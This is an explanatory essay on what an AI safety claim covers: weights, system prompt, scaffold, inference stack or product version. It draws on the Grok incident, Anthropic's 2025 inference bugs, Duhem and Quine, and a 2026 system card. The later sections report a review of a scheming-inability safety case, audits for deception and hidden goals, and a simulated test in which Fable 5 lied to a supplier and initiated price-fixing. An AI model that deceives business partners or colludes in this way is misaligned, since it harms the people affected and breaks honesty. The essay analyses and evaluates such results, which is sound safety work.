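# What an AI Safety Claim Is About: Model Weights, System Prompt, Scaffold or Product Version

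## What a safety claim about an AI product refers to

A chatbot consists of a language model and the software around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are learned during training and determine how it turns input into output. Other programs screen what users type, add instructions, connect the model to search engines or databases, and check the answer before it appears. Companies that sell chatbots publish claims about their safety, usually backed by test results. When a product later fails, whether the failure contradicts the claim depends on which part of the product the claim was about.

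Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller to give a small child, and the chatbot answers with an adult dose. Its maker replies that "the model" was not at fault. That reply is right only if two conditions hold. First, something other than the weights must have caused the error, so that the same weights would have given a safe answer with that other thing fixed. Second, the safety claim people relied on must have been about the weights and not about the chatbot the parent was using. The first condition can hold without the second, in which case the company is right about the source of the error but wrong about what the claim covered.

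xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave a reply of this kind in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company blamed an update to a "code path upstream of the @grok bot" and stressed that this was "independent of the underlying language model", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* gives the more specific version: an outdated instruction had slipped into Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's messages, and led the bot to mirror the tone of posts on X, extremist ones included. The update may well have been independent of the model. The posts were not, since a language model wrote every one of them. xAI's account implies only that the model would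 have written something else without the stray instruction.

### The components of a product

The parent's question first reaches the chatbot's input filters, which are classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and routing rules that can block a request or send it to another model. If a rule sends medical questions to a cheaper model, the answer comes from different weights than the ones whose test results the company published. Next, the product puts the system prompt in front of the question. A line such as "always give a specific number and never refer customers to a doctor" could turn a cautious answer into a reckless one. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that lets a model act in steps, with tools, memory and sub-tasks. Here it might run a web search and give the model a page on adult doses.

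All this text goes to the inference stack, the software and hardware that run the weights and produce the output. Engineers sometimes store weights at lower numerical precision to save money, and they set how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, so the same weights can produce different answers on different stacks. The weights are first used at this stage, and they may encode a wrong dose. Output filters then check the draft answer and either pass it or block it.

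Up to three parties have a hand in this. The developer trains the model, the operator builds a service on it, and the user types the question. The typical division of control looks like this, though contracts and products vary:

| Component | Who usually controls it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Input filters | Developer, sometimes the operator as well | Whenever someone adds or tunes a rule, often within days |
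| System prompt | Operator | At will, within minutes |
| Scaffold | Operator, or the maker of third-party software | With each software release |
| Inference stack | Whoever hosts the weights: the developer, a cloud company or the operator | Often, and mostly without notice |
| Weights | Developer; for openly released weights, anyone who downloads them | New versions every few weeks or months |
| Output filters | Developer, sometimes the operator as well | As for input filters |

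A configuration is one full combination of these components, and the reference configuration is the one in which a company measured a published safety result. Because the components change at different speeds, a product can differ from its reference configuration within days of the test and still keep its name. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the Grok update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, and *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the outburst lasted 16 hours. Afterwards xAI removed the code, reworked the system and published the new system prompt.

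xAI was developer and operator at once, so its reply moved the fault between two parts of its own product. A hospital that rents a model from a developer and writes its own system prompt is in a different position. There the same reply moves the fault from one organisation to another.

### Bearer, property, conditions, period

Engineers who assess software and other complex systems define a claim more strictly than everyday use does. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard for the vocabulary of assurance, defines it as a true-false statement about limits on the value of an "unambiguously defined property", for a certain duration and "under stated conditions". According to the notes, the property belongs to a "system-of-interest", and its value, the duration and the conditions may all be uncertain.

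By this definition, a safety claim about an AI product has four parts. The bearer is the thing the claim is about, such as a set of weights or a product at a given date. The property is the quality the bearer is claimed to have. The conditions are the circumstances in which it should have that property, and the period is how long it should have it. The standard explicitly excludes assurance of "a service being operated and managed on an ongoing basis". A chatbot is such a service, so the borrowed definition helps least with the period.

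"The model is safe" fixes none of the four. "The model" can mean the weights or the app. "Safe" is hardly better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should take in all research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, with bias and loss of privacy alongside catastrophes. Anyone who uses the word that broadly has to add which harm is meant. For the painkiller case the vague sentence could become any of the following, with numbers invented for illustration:

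- A claim about the weights: snapshot A (the weights as saved at one moment of training), run on the developer's own inference stack with no system prompt, tools or filters, states an unsafe child dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to a fixed set of test questions. This holds for as long as anyone runs that snapshot on that stack.
- A claim about a configuration: snapshot A on the same stack, with version 12 of the system prompt, the search tool and all filters switched on, states an unsafe child dose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers to the same questions. This holds until someone changes any of these parts.
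- A claim about the product: the chatbot that the public reaches through the company's app states an unsafe child dose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers to parents' questions between 1 January and 30 June, whatever updates the company makes in that time.

Suppose the company rewrote the system prompt in March and the product gave the adult doses in April. Those doses count against the product claim. They don't count against the configuration claim, because version 12 was no longer running, and they count against the weights claim only if snapshot A gives the same doses without a system prompt or scaffold. If the company published only "the model is safe", it can choose after the failure which of these claims it meant.

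No single bearer of a safety claim is right for every purpose. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts upstream work on the general capabilities of AI models with the older, downstream practice of judging a system where people will use it. The same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. Car makers have a standard that permits safety analysis of a component apart from any particular vehicle. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on an electric motor analysed this way, found the analysis difficult because customers might fit one motor per wheel, two at the rear, or one on the rear axle, and the engineers had to consider every arrangement. A safety claim about model weights is difficult for the same reason, and it has to cover far more arrangements.

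### The logic of a failed prediction

A claim about weights leads to a prediction about a product only with help from other assumptions. If the weights are safe (W), and the system prompt is harmless (P), and the scaffold works (S), and the product runs the version that the company described (V), then the chatbot will state a safe dose (O). In symbols, with ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then":

(W ∧ P ∧ S ∧ V) → O

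The chatbot states an unsafe dose, so O is false. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", it follows that

¬(W ∧ P ∧ S ∧ V), which is equivalent to ¬W ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬S ∨ ¬V

At least one of the four assumptions is false, but the failure does not show which. Including filters and the inference stack would add more assumptions.

Testing the product claim requires no such extra assumptions. Once everyone accepts that the transcripts are genuine and the doses in them unsafe, enough of these transcripts refute the claim, whichever component went wrong. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, draws a similar contrast in astronomy. Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, is refuted if a planet's observed positions do not lie on such an ellipse. To predict an orbit from Newton's laws of motion and gravity, an astronomer must add assumptions, for example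 that only gravity acts on the planets and that the sun is far more massive than they are.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point in *La Théorie physique* (1906), in the chapter translated as *Physical Theory and Experiment*, using Léon Foucault's measurement of the speed of light as an example. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Many concluded that the particle hypothesis was false. Duhem objected that the prediction depended on the whole of Newton's optics, including assumptions about how water attracts and repels the particles, so the experiment showed that the system contained an error but not where the error was. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer an ailment from the state of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take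 out the wheels and examine them one by one.

In that comparison, staff at an AI company are more like the watchmaker, and a customer who has only the app is like the doctor. The staff can keep the same weights, restore last month's system prompt and ask about the painkiller again. They cannot isolate the weights completely, because weights produce no output without an inference stack and an input.

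In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) went much further. He argued that statements about the world meet experience "only as a corporate body", and that this body is the whole of science, including logic and mathematics. So, he wrote, "any statement can be held true come what may", given drastic enough adjustments elsewhere. Someone who insists that there are brick houses on Elm Street could, in an extreme case, dismiss contrary sightings as hallucinations.

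Duhem and Quine differ on which statements the idea covers and how many are tested at once. Duhem confined his thesis to physics and exempted physiology, while Quine applied his to every statement. Duhem thought that only a limited group of hypotheses was tested together. Gillies agrees, pointing out that the astronomers who used Newton's laws to calculate the orbit of Uranus did not also assume that bees make honey from nectar. Duhem also relied on what he called good sense. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot could, logically, have gone on defending light particles after Foucault's result, but Duhem thought this would have been unreasonable, and Biot gave up. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's thesis does not imply that adjustments elsewhere can always save a hypothesis. Gillies thinks Duhem would have accepted, as a matter of pure logic, that they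 can.

The narrower version is the useful one for AI products. When an answer seems to contradict a safety claim, the error could lie in only a few places: a handful of components, the version label, the transcript or the judgement that the answer was dangerous. If a company could revise any belief, as Quine allows, it could maintain that "the weights are safe" through any record of failures by blaming the prompt, then the search tool, then the version, and finally by calling the transcripts forgeries. Quine did not recommend this, and he expected people to prefer the revision that least disturbs their other beliefs.

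Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes correct. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than one degree from the predicted place. Leverrier tried the same with a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit and postulated a planet he called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and the anomaly was explained only when Einstein replaced Newton's theory. The two problems had looked much alike beforehand, and both conjectures had the merit of giving observers a place to look. The conditions for justifiably reassigning an AI failure to another component start from a similar requirement.

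The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts a further worry that if the evidence leaves open which belief to drop, the interests of the people choosing may decide. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that this argument moves from a weak thesis about logic to a much stronger one about what evidence can settle. His reply is good where the evidence is open to everyone. With a commercial chatbot, however, the company whose claim is in question often holds the old prompts, logs and earlier snapshots that could narrow the choice.

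### Cause, responsibility and refutation

Disputes about AI failures tend to run three questions together: what caused the failure, who is responsible for it, and which claim it refutes.

A cause here means something whose absence would have prevented the failure, and a failure usually has more than one. Deleting the line about specific numbers from the system prompt would remove the adult dose, and so would training the weights to ignore such lines. Before xAI published its explanation, Czopek (2025) judged in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it drew on had all likely played a role. Engadget reported that Musk had said a day earlier that the bot was "too compliant to user prompts", which could describe the weights as easily as the prompt. These explanations can all be true alongside xAI's later account. Experiments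 that change one component at a time can show that a component mattered, but not that it was the only one that did.

Responsibility depends on who controlled the component, what they could have foreseen and what they had undertaken to do. xAI controlled both the model and the instructions, so it was just as responsible after the fault was found in the instructions. In the hospital's case, the location of the fault could matter a great deal. McDermid and colleagues regard a traceable link between the safety work on a model and the safety work on its uses as fundamental for allocating responsibility. Such a link gives the parties facts to argue from, but they still have to agree on what duties they had to each other.

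Whether a failure refutes a safety claim depends on how the claim is worded. Suppose the hospital's system prompt caused the unsafe dose, and everyone agrees that the hospital is responsible. The failure still refutes a developer's claim that the model gives safe doses under any operator's system prompt. It doesn't refute a claim about the bare weights alone. A developer that never published a claim about doses has no such claim to refute, but it may still bear some responsibility for the harm.

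## The weights: whether a model can be safe on its own

A developer that calls its weights safe may mean that the model gives safe answers with any system prompt or scaffold. Or the developer may mean only that the model gave safe answers in the company's own tests. The second claim is far weaker, and it can still be true after failures that would disprove the first.

### Four readings of "these weights are safe"

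A safety claim about weights is about what would happen if someone ran them. The interpretations below differ in which ways of running the weights they include. The numbers are invented.

| Reading | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal claim | In no configuration does the product state an unsafe child dose | One unsafe dose in any configuration |
| Reference claim | In the reference configuration, fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers contain an unsafe dose | One repeat of the test in that configuration with a clearly higher rate |
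| Tendency claim | In ordinary use by parents and hospitals, fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers contain an unsafe dose | One fair sample of ordinary conversations with a clearly higher rate |
| Inability claim | Nobody can get these weights to help a novice make a nerve agent, however they set them up | One success with any prompt, tools or scaffold |

No set of weights can make every product that uses it safe. An operator could write a scaffold that discards the model's output and prints an adult dose for a child, and that product would be dangerous whichever weights it used.

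Inability claims and tendency claims are refuted by different evidence. A single success in getting help with a nerve agent refutes an inability claim, while a thousand failed attempts support it only to the extent that the people trying were skilled and persistent. The developer can't object that the successful scaffold was unusual or came from a third party, because the claim covered every scaffold. A single bad transcript is only weak evidence against a tendency claim. If exactly 1 answer in 1,000 contains an unsafe dose, a run of 1,000 questions will include at least one such answer about 63% of the time. Only about 0.4% of runs would include five or more, so five would be serious evidence against the claim. The questions also have to come from ordinary use. If someone spends an hour tricking the model into giving an adult dose with a contrived story, the developer can fairly say that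 the claim doesn't cover this.

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) builds on much the same distinction. It describes alignment as often dependent on context and preferences, and capability control as setting hard limits that should hold even when someone is trying to break them. Inability claims need evidence that such limits hold, and the evidence must be about the system the claim covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its AI was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue goals of its own covertly. The reviewers point out that such a claim concerns what the deployed system could do, which a narrow test of the base model does not cover.

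A success also counts only if the model contributed to it. If a scaffold contains a complete recipe and the model merely copies it out, the success is due to the recipe. A workable inability claim is therefore that people with both the model and the scaffold get no closer to the nerve agent than people with the scaffold alone.

### Narayanan and Kapoor against O'Keefe

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attacked the idea of safe weights altogether. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can even ask a meaningful safety question about a model without first specifying the context in which people will use it. Their argument is mainly about misuse and runs roughly like this:

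1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside it. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the malice sits in the web page or attachment it leads to.
2. The model has no access to those facts, and a person with bad intentions can withhold them.
3. So the model cannot separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones. It can only refuse the whole class or answer the whole class.
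4. Refusing the whole class costs too much. To be certain of never helping a bioterrorist, a model would have to refuse everyone who does bioengineering.
5. Therefore no amount of training makes the weights safe against most misuse, and the main defences have to sit elsewhere.

They use disinformation as an example, citing research which found that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false ones did. A model that never wrote a falsehood could still summarise real news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context separately.

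The premise about missing context has held up well. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) criticizes safety training for the same reason. The model has to infer the context from what the user writes, and anyone can claim to be a virologist. The paper proposes that providers verify their users and give risky answers only to those who pass. This would supply some of the missing context through the provider's software rather than the weights, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

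The premise that refusals would block too many legitimate uses is weaker, and they partly concede this. They make exceptions for outputs that are objectionable however they are used, such as sexual images of children. Their original example was non-consensual intimate images, but they withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person depicted consented. Yet they add that many developers refuse to generate any nudity, and they call this a worthwhile trade. So even when a model lacks context, a developer can train the weights to refuse a whole class of requests if doing so blocks few legitimate uses. Such training won't help when the model would have to refuse to write emails.

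The case for having models refuse some biology requests may be getting stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on creating pathogens was already readily available and that the hard steps were in the laboratory. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that by that year Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Also by then, OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, as a precaution. A developer can justify wrongly refusing more honest biologists when the possible harm is greater.

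The essay's argument is also narrower than its title. Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and adversarial inputs, and they set aside people's reliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they think studying models makes sense. The painkiller question from the previous section is a case of relying on medical advice. A parent who asks about a small child has already supplied the most important context. If the model answers with an adult dose and nothing in the prompt led it to do so, better weights would have avoided the mistake.

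Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied in May 2024 with a post titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He accepted several of the essay's points but rejected its blanket conclusion. He argued that some safety measures make sense on the model itself and others on the system or its surroundings, and that choosing between them takes skill.

O'Keefe asks where a developer should intervene, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can call a model safe without naming a context, so they are partly answering different questions. A developer can make a product safer by working on the weights even if the phrase "safe weights" is incomplete, and Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that aligning models is not useless. They still disagree with O'Keefe about where defences against misuse should go by default. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to lie outside the model almost always,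 while O'Keefe wants the choice made case by case.

A later experiment supports O'Keefe's view. *Deep Ignorance* removed material on biological threats from a model's training text, so the model never learned it. The paper then tested whether fine-tuning (training the finished weights further on chosen data) could add the knowledge back. According to the University of Oxford, the model withstood fine-tuning on up to 25,000 papers on subjects such as virology and bioweapons, over 10,000 steps and more than 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Older methods were less than a tenth as effective. Here the safety property is in the weights themselves and doesn't depend on a filter or system prompt.

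The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. So the evidence supports an inability claim about the weights alone, up to a certain amount of fine-tuning, but refutes an inability claim that covers every scaffold.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The download doesn't include the developer's filters, system prompt, scaffold or monitoring, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. *Deep Ignorance*, the research group EleutherAI's summary of its filtering study, argues that refusal training and input filters are plausible safeguards only when the only way to reach the model is through interfaces the developer monitors.

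Releasing a model's weights changes which safety claims a developer can usefully make. A company that runs its own chatbot can test the whole configuration, publish the result and then keep the configuration much the same. If it releases the weights, anyone can run them in a different configuration from the first day, so tests done with the company's filters on are very weak evidence of how the downloaded model will behave. The useful claims are then about the weights, and they have to allow for system prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning that the developer will never see.

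*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested language models as controllers for a robotic carer and found a median rate of safety violations of 23.7% among 26 proprietary models and 72.8% among 46 open-weight ones. This gap does not isolate the effect of missing layers outside the weights, because the models also differ in their weights, size and release date. Testers can reach a proprietary model only through a service that its maker controls or licenses, so the results include the effect of any filters running there.

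Narayanan and Kapoor drew a different conclusion from the same facts. They argued that if the defences lie mostly outside models, publishing the weights may make little difference to safety, and that assessments should measure marginal risk, meaning what the release adds to what people could already do. In early 2024 they judged that risk, for the models of the time, to be low for automated searches for software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The defences they have in mind are largely outside the product altogether, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, and work the same way whoever runs the weights. They grant closed models one notable advantage, which is that a company hosting its own model can review hundreds of requests from one account and find abuse that no single request would reveal.

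### Behaviour as a function of weights, scaffolding and context

Context matters without any malicious user, too. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour B of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

M stands for the model weights. S is the scaffolding, defined broadly as the prompt, memory, retrieval, tools and user interface. C is the context of use, which covers the users, the task and who oversees it.

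They ask the reader to imagine two tools for doctors that run identical weights. Tool A passes each question straight to the model and shows the first answer. Tool B makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. Asked about a drug interaction, A answers the question as put, while B points out the missing details and waits for them before answering. So f(M, S_A, C) differs from f(M, S_B, C) although M is the same. A score for M alone would be the same for both tools, so a hospital could not use it to tell which behaviour it is buying. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle determine it, and in this sense data on M do not identify the behaviour.

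Nobody can run M alone, so a benchmark measures f(M, S₀, C₀), where S₀ is often a bare prompt and C₀ a list of test questions. The result is good evidence about that combination, but it shouldn't be read as the value of f for every other S and C.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave 15 medical, legal and technical questions to three models under four system prompts, which makes 60 transcripts per model and 180 in all. Twelve of the questions left out something that a good answer would need, and three were complete and served as a check. One system prompt was plain. The others told the model to ask for missing details first, to propose a plan and wait for confirmation, or to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Two raters, who did not know which prompt lay behind a transcript, scored it from 0 to 2 on several qualities, among them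 how far it helped the user verify the answer. Where they disagreed, the lower score stood. The average scores for verification on the incomplete questions were:

| Model | Plain | Ask first | Plan and confirm | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The prompt written to help users check answers brought Claude's score to the maximum in all twelve transcripts but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o's. Llama scored highest under the plain prompt, although its differences could be chance (p = 0.063). So a hospital could not infer a system prompt's effect from the prompt alone either, and would need to test it with the model it planned to use.

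Each number in the table comes from only 12 transcripts, so GPT-4o's perfectly flat row may be partly luck. The paper warns against reading much into a similarly flat row for Llama on another quality. All four "scaffolds" were system prompts, with no tools, memory or retrieval, and the context of use stayed the same. Above all, the raters scored help with verification, not whether a model would assist with a weapon or deceive its operator. Refusals of that kind could vary much more or much less across prompts.

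A defender of claims about weights can argue that if a property holds for every S and every C, then S and C make no difference to it, and it belongs to M. This is logically correct. "For all S and C, f(M, S, C) has the property" is true or false of M alone, just as a glass is fragile in its own right even though it takes a blow to break it. Vishwarupe and colleagues do not dispute this, since they call properties of models genuine targets of evaluation. They deny that a test under one S and C shows what happens under the others.

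It is hard to find a property of this kind that anyone would want. Llama 4 Scout scored zero in all 60 of its transcripts for letting the user steer how it reached an answer, even under the system prompt that told it to propose a plan and wait. Even this consistent result doesn't describe the weights alone, because a programmer could write a scaffold that requests a plan, stops the model there and resumes only when the user approves. The product would then let users steer it with the same weights. Safety isn't a property of this kind either if S can be anything at all, because S could be the scaffold that prints an adult dose.

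The reply works once the range of conditions is limited. A developer might claim that snapshot A gives safe doses under any system prompt that hospital staff would plausibly write, with no tools and no fine-tuning. This is still a useful claim about the weights, but the limits are part of it, and the evidence has to come from a representative sample of such prompts. The model trained on filtered data supports a similarly limited claim that it lacks certain knowledge, even after fine-tuning, up to a stated amount, as long as nobody supplies that knowledge from outside.

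### When two sets of weights are the same model

So far M has stood for one specific model, but companies use a single name for models that are not identical. By the strictest test, two models are the same only if every number in their weights matches. A company can check this by comparing hashes of the weight files. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file does.

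A compressed copy, which stores each weight at lower precision, fails that test because nearly all of them change slightly. Most answers stay the same. But a model writes by scoring every possible next token, and a small rounding error can reverse the order of two close scores. If "5" scores 2.31 and "10" scores 2.29 in a sentence about a dose, a shift of a few hundredths is enough to put "10" ahead.

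Agreement between a compressed model and the original on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a rare failure has stayed rare. Suppose compression changes 1 answer in 100, and 1 in 10 of the changed answers becomes unsafe. The compressed model agrees with the original 99% of the time, but it gives one extra unsafe answer per 1,000, which would double a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A developer should repeat the safety test on the compressed model before applying a safety claim about the original to it.

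Fine-tuned derivatives differ more from the original. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists fine-tuning, scale and prompting among the things that can change a model's behaviour qualitatively. If a hospital trains snapshot A further on its own records and the resulting model gives bad doses, the developer can fairly say that a claim about snapshot A did not cover that model, unless the developer claimed that the safeguards survive fine-tuning.

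Inability claims depend on how much further training is considered. If a few hundred examples are enough to bring out a dangerous skill, most of the skill was probably in the original weights, but if it takes a huge new collection of specialist text, much of it comes from that text. There is no natural line between these cases, so anyone making the claim has to set a limit, for instance a number of tokens, as the filtering study allows.

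A model can also give wrong answers when its weights are exactly right, as happened with Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's leading models, in August 2025. Anthropic's status notice, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), reports that some requests got worse answers from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August. Users may have seen malformed responses, "lower intelligence" or trouble with tools. Anthropic attributed the problem to a rollout of its inference stack, which it had since reversed for Opus 4.1, and said that Opus 4 was also affected. Willison recalls in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic had emphasised that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Anthropic may have kept to that policy throughout the incident, but some users still got worse answers for 56.5 hours.

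Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains three bugs that affected Claude within a few weeks. One of them matches the status notice in dates and affected models. On 25 August engineers deployed a faulty setting to servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. The answer to a question in English could have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Third-party platforms were not affected, so if two customers asked Opus 4.1 the same question on the same day, only the one using Anthropic's own service risked a corrupted answer.

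Another bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The third bug came from numerical precision. The model computed the probabilities of the next token in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, moved some operations to 32 bits. The two calculations could produce different most probable tokens, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped from consideration. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. They removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

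Anthropic says its evaluations missed these bugs partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice posted on Anthropic's status page on 9 September, said that detailed user reports helped isolate the bugs and that the company never intentionally degrades quality because of demand.

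The formula B = f(M, S, C) has no separate place for faults like these. It needs a fourth input, I, for the inference stack:

B = f(M, I, S, C)

The postmortem describes garbled text and broken code and reports no dangerous answers, but a bug that can drop the most probable token could also drop the correct digit in a dose. Had that happened, Anthropic could truthfully have said the weights were fine. A reference claim that named the earlier stack would still have been true, but a claim about what customers get when they ask for Claude Opus 4.1 would have been false. Anthropic's engineers could support their diagnosis by reversing the rollout and seeing the fault disappear. Customers cannot compute a hash of a file on Anthropic's servers, so they must rely on complaints and on statistical tests of which model an API serves.

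## System prompts and filters around the same weights

In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software. Claude Fable 5, which has extra filters, went on general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the abilities and risks of both, gives results for the bare weights next to results for the same weights with a system prompt and filters. Readers can therefore estimate how much of the product's safety comes from the weights and how much from the system prompt and filters.

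### One set of weights, two products

Fable's extra filters are classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, and for work on building frontier language models. If one triggers in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and a notice identifies the model that answered. If the request comes from another company's software through the API, Anthropic by default blocks it and returns a reason.

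Answers labeled Fable 5 come from two sets of weights, Fable's own and those of Opus 4.8. Fallbacks to Opus are rare in everyday use, and Anthropic's launch post puts them at less than 5% of sessions. But when Anthropic had an automated investigator try to coax Fable into helping with misuse, over half of the transcripts contained a switch to Opus. A claim that Fable 5 won't help with cyberattacks is therefore partly a claim about Opus 4.8.

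Anthropic chose which product to test according to the question:

| Question | What Anthropic tested |
|---|---|
| Could the model help someone make chemical or biological weapons? | Mythos 5, and for many tests an earlier version without its trained refusals |
| How hard is it to get past the cyber filters? | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with very similar filters |
| How does it handle harmful requests, child safety and self-harm? | The weights without a system prompt, and Fable 5 on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app |
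| Is it politically even-handed? | Fable 5 with its public system prompt |
| Does it refuse malicious tasks when it acts as an agent? | Mythos 5 |
| Does it deceive users, pursue goals of its own or cooperate with misuse? | Mostly Mythos 5, with a small extra test of Fable 5 |

It makes sense to test the weights for dangerous abilities with as little around them as possible, since someone who stole the weights would not have the filters. Anthropic left Fable out of the agent tests because a filter might act on the request before it reached the model, and the score would then reflect both the filter and the model.

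The last row of the table covers what Anthropic calls alignment, where the company applied one product's result to the other. Its automated audit found that Mythos 5 misbehaved rarely, at about the same level as Opus 4.8. In the launch post, Anthropic reasoned that "Fable 5's level of alignment will be similar" because the underlying model is the same.

That is a reasonable inference, though not a measurement. Anthropic ran about 2,900 investigations per model with a variety of system prompts and scaffolds, so the finding doesn't depend on one bare prompt. Fallbacks shouldn't change the average much either, since Opus 4.8 had a similar score. But Anthropic says most of this testing left aside specific products such as the Claude app and did not focus on differences caused by the apps or filters. A reader who uses the finding to estimate how often the Claude app deceives people has to assume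 that nothing in the app makes deception more likely.

The small extra test of Fable, with filters on, only partly fills this gap. It ran about 440 investigations per model, each limited to 50 actions, and used only the scenarios designed to bring out misuse. Overall, Fable was less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 and other recent models. Anthropic therefore has direct evidence that Fable resists misuse, but its evidence on whether Fable deceives users or acts recklessly on their behalf comes mostly from Mythos.

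Bad results must carry over between products with the same weights if good ones do. Andon Labs, an outside tester, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business against other models. Fable falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted lower prices, and it was the only model to initiate price-fixing with its rivals. None of the filters triggered in this test, so, as Anthropic notes, the results are entirely about the underlying Mythos 5 model. The price-fixing can't be treated as specific to the public product.

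On 25 June, Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026), changing the overall level of alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. For the sixteen days before that, anyone who quoted the summary was quoting a weaker safety claim than the one Anthropic argued for in the body. The difference had nothing to do with the weights or the product.

### Self-harm conversations with and without a system prompt

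The system prompt made the largest visible difference in conversations about suicide and self-harm. On single messages the weights looked close to perfect, with 99.34% harmless responses from Fable 5 and no system prompt. Longer conversations were another matter. For these, Anthropic's policy experts wrote descriptions of a user's character, aims and tactics, a Claude model played that user, and the model under test replied. A conversation counted as appropriate only if the model behaved appropriately from start to finish. These are the shares that passed:

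| Model | No system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (±14) | not offered there |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (±13) | not offered there |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |

The ranking of the three models with results in both columns reverses on claude.ai. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, comes first and Fable 5 comes last.

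The margins are wide. A margin of 14 points is about what 50 independent conversations would give. Suppose the margins are 95% intervals, as they are elsewhere in the card, and the results are independent. Then the margin on a difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For Fable's rise from 58% to 96%, this is √(14² + 6²), or about 15 points. The comparisons that matter come out as follows:

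| Comparison | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5: claude.ai over no system prompt | 38 points | ±15 |
| Opus 4.8: claude.ai over no system prompt | 24 points | ±12 |
| Sonnet 4.6: claude.ai over no system prompt | 8 points | ±12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 over Fable 5, no system prompt | 16 points | ±17 |
| Fable 5 over Opus 4.8, on claude.ai | 11 points | ±9 |
| Fable 5 over Sonnet 4.6, on claude.ai | 14 points | ±10 |

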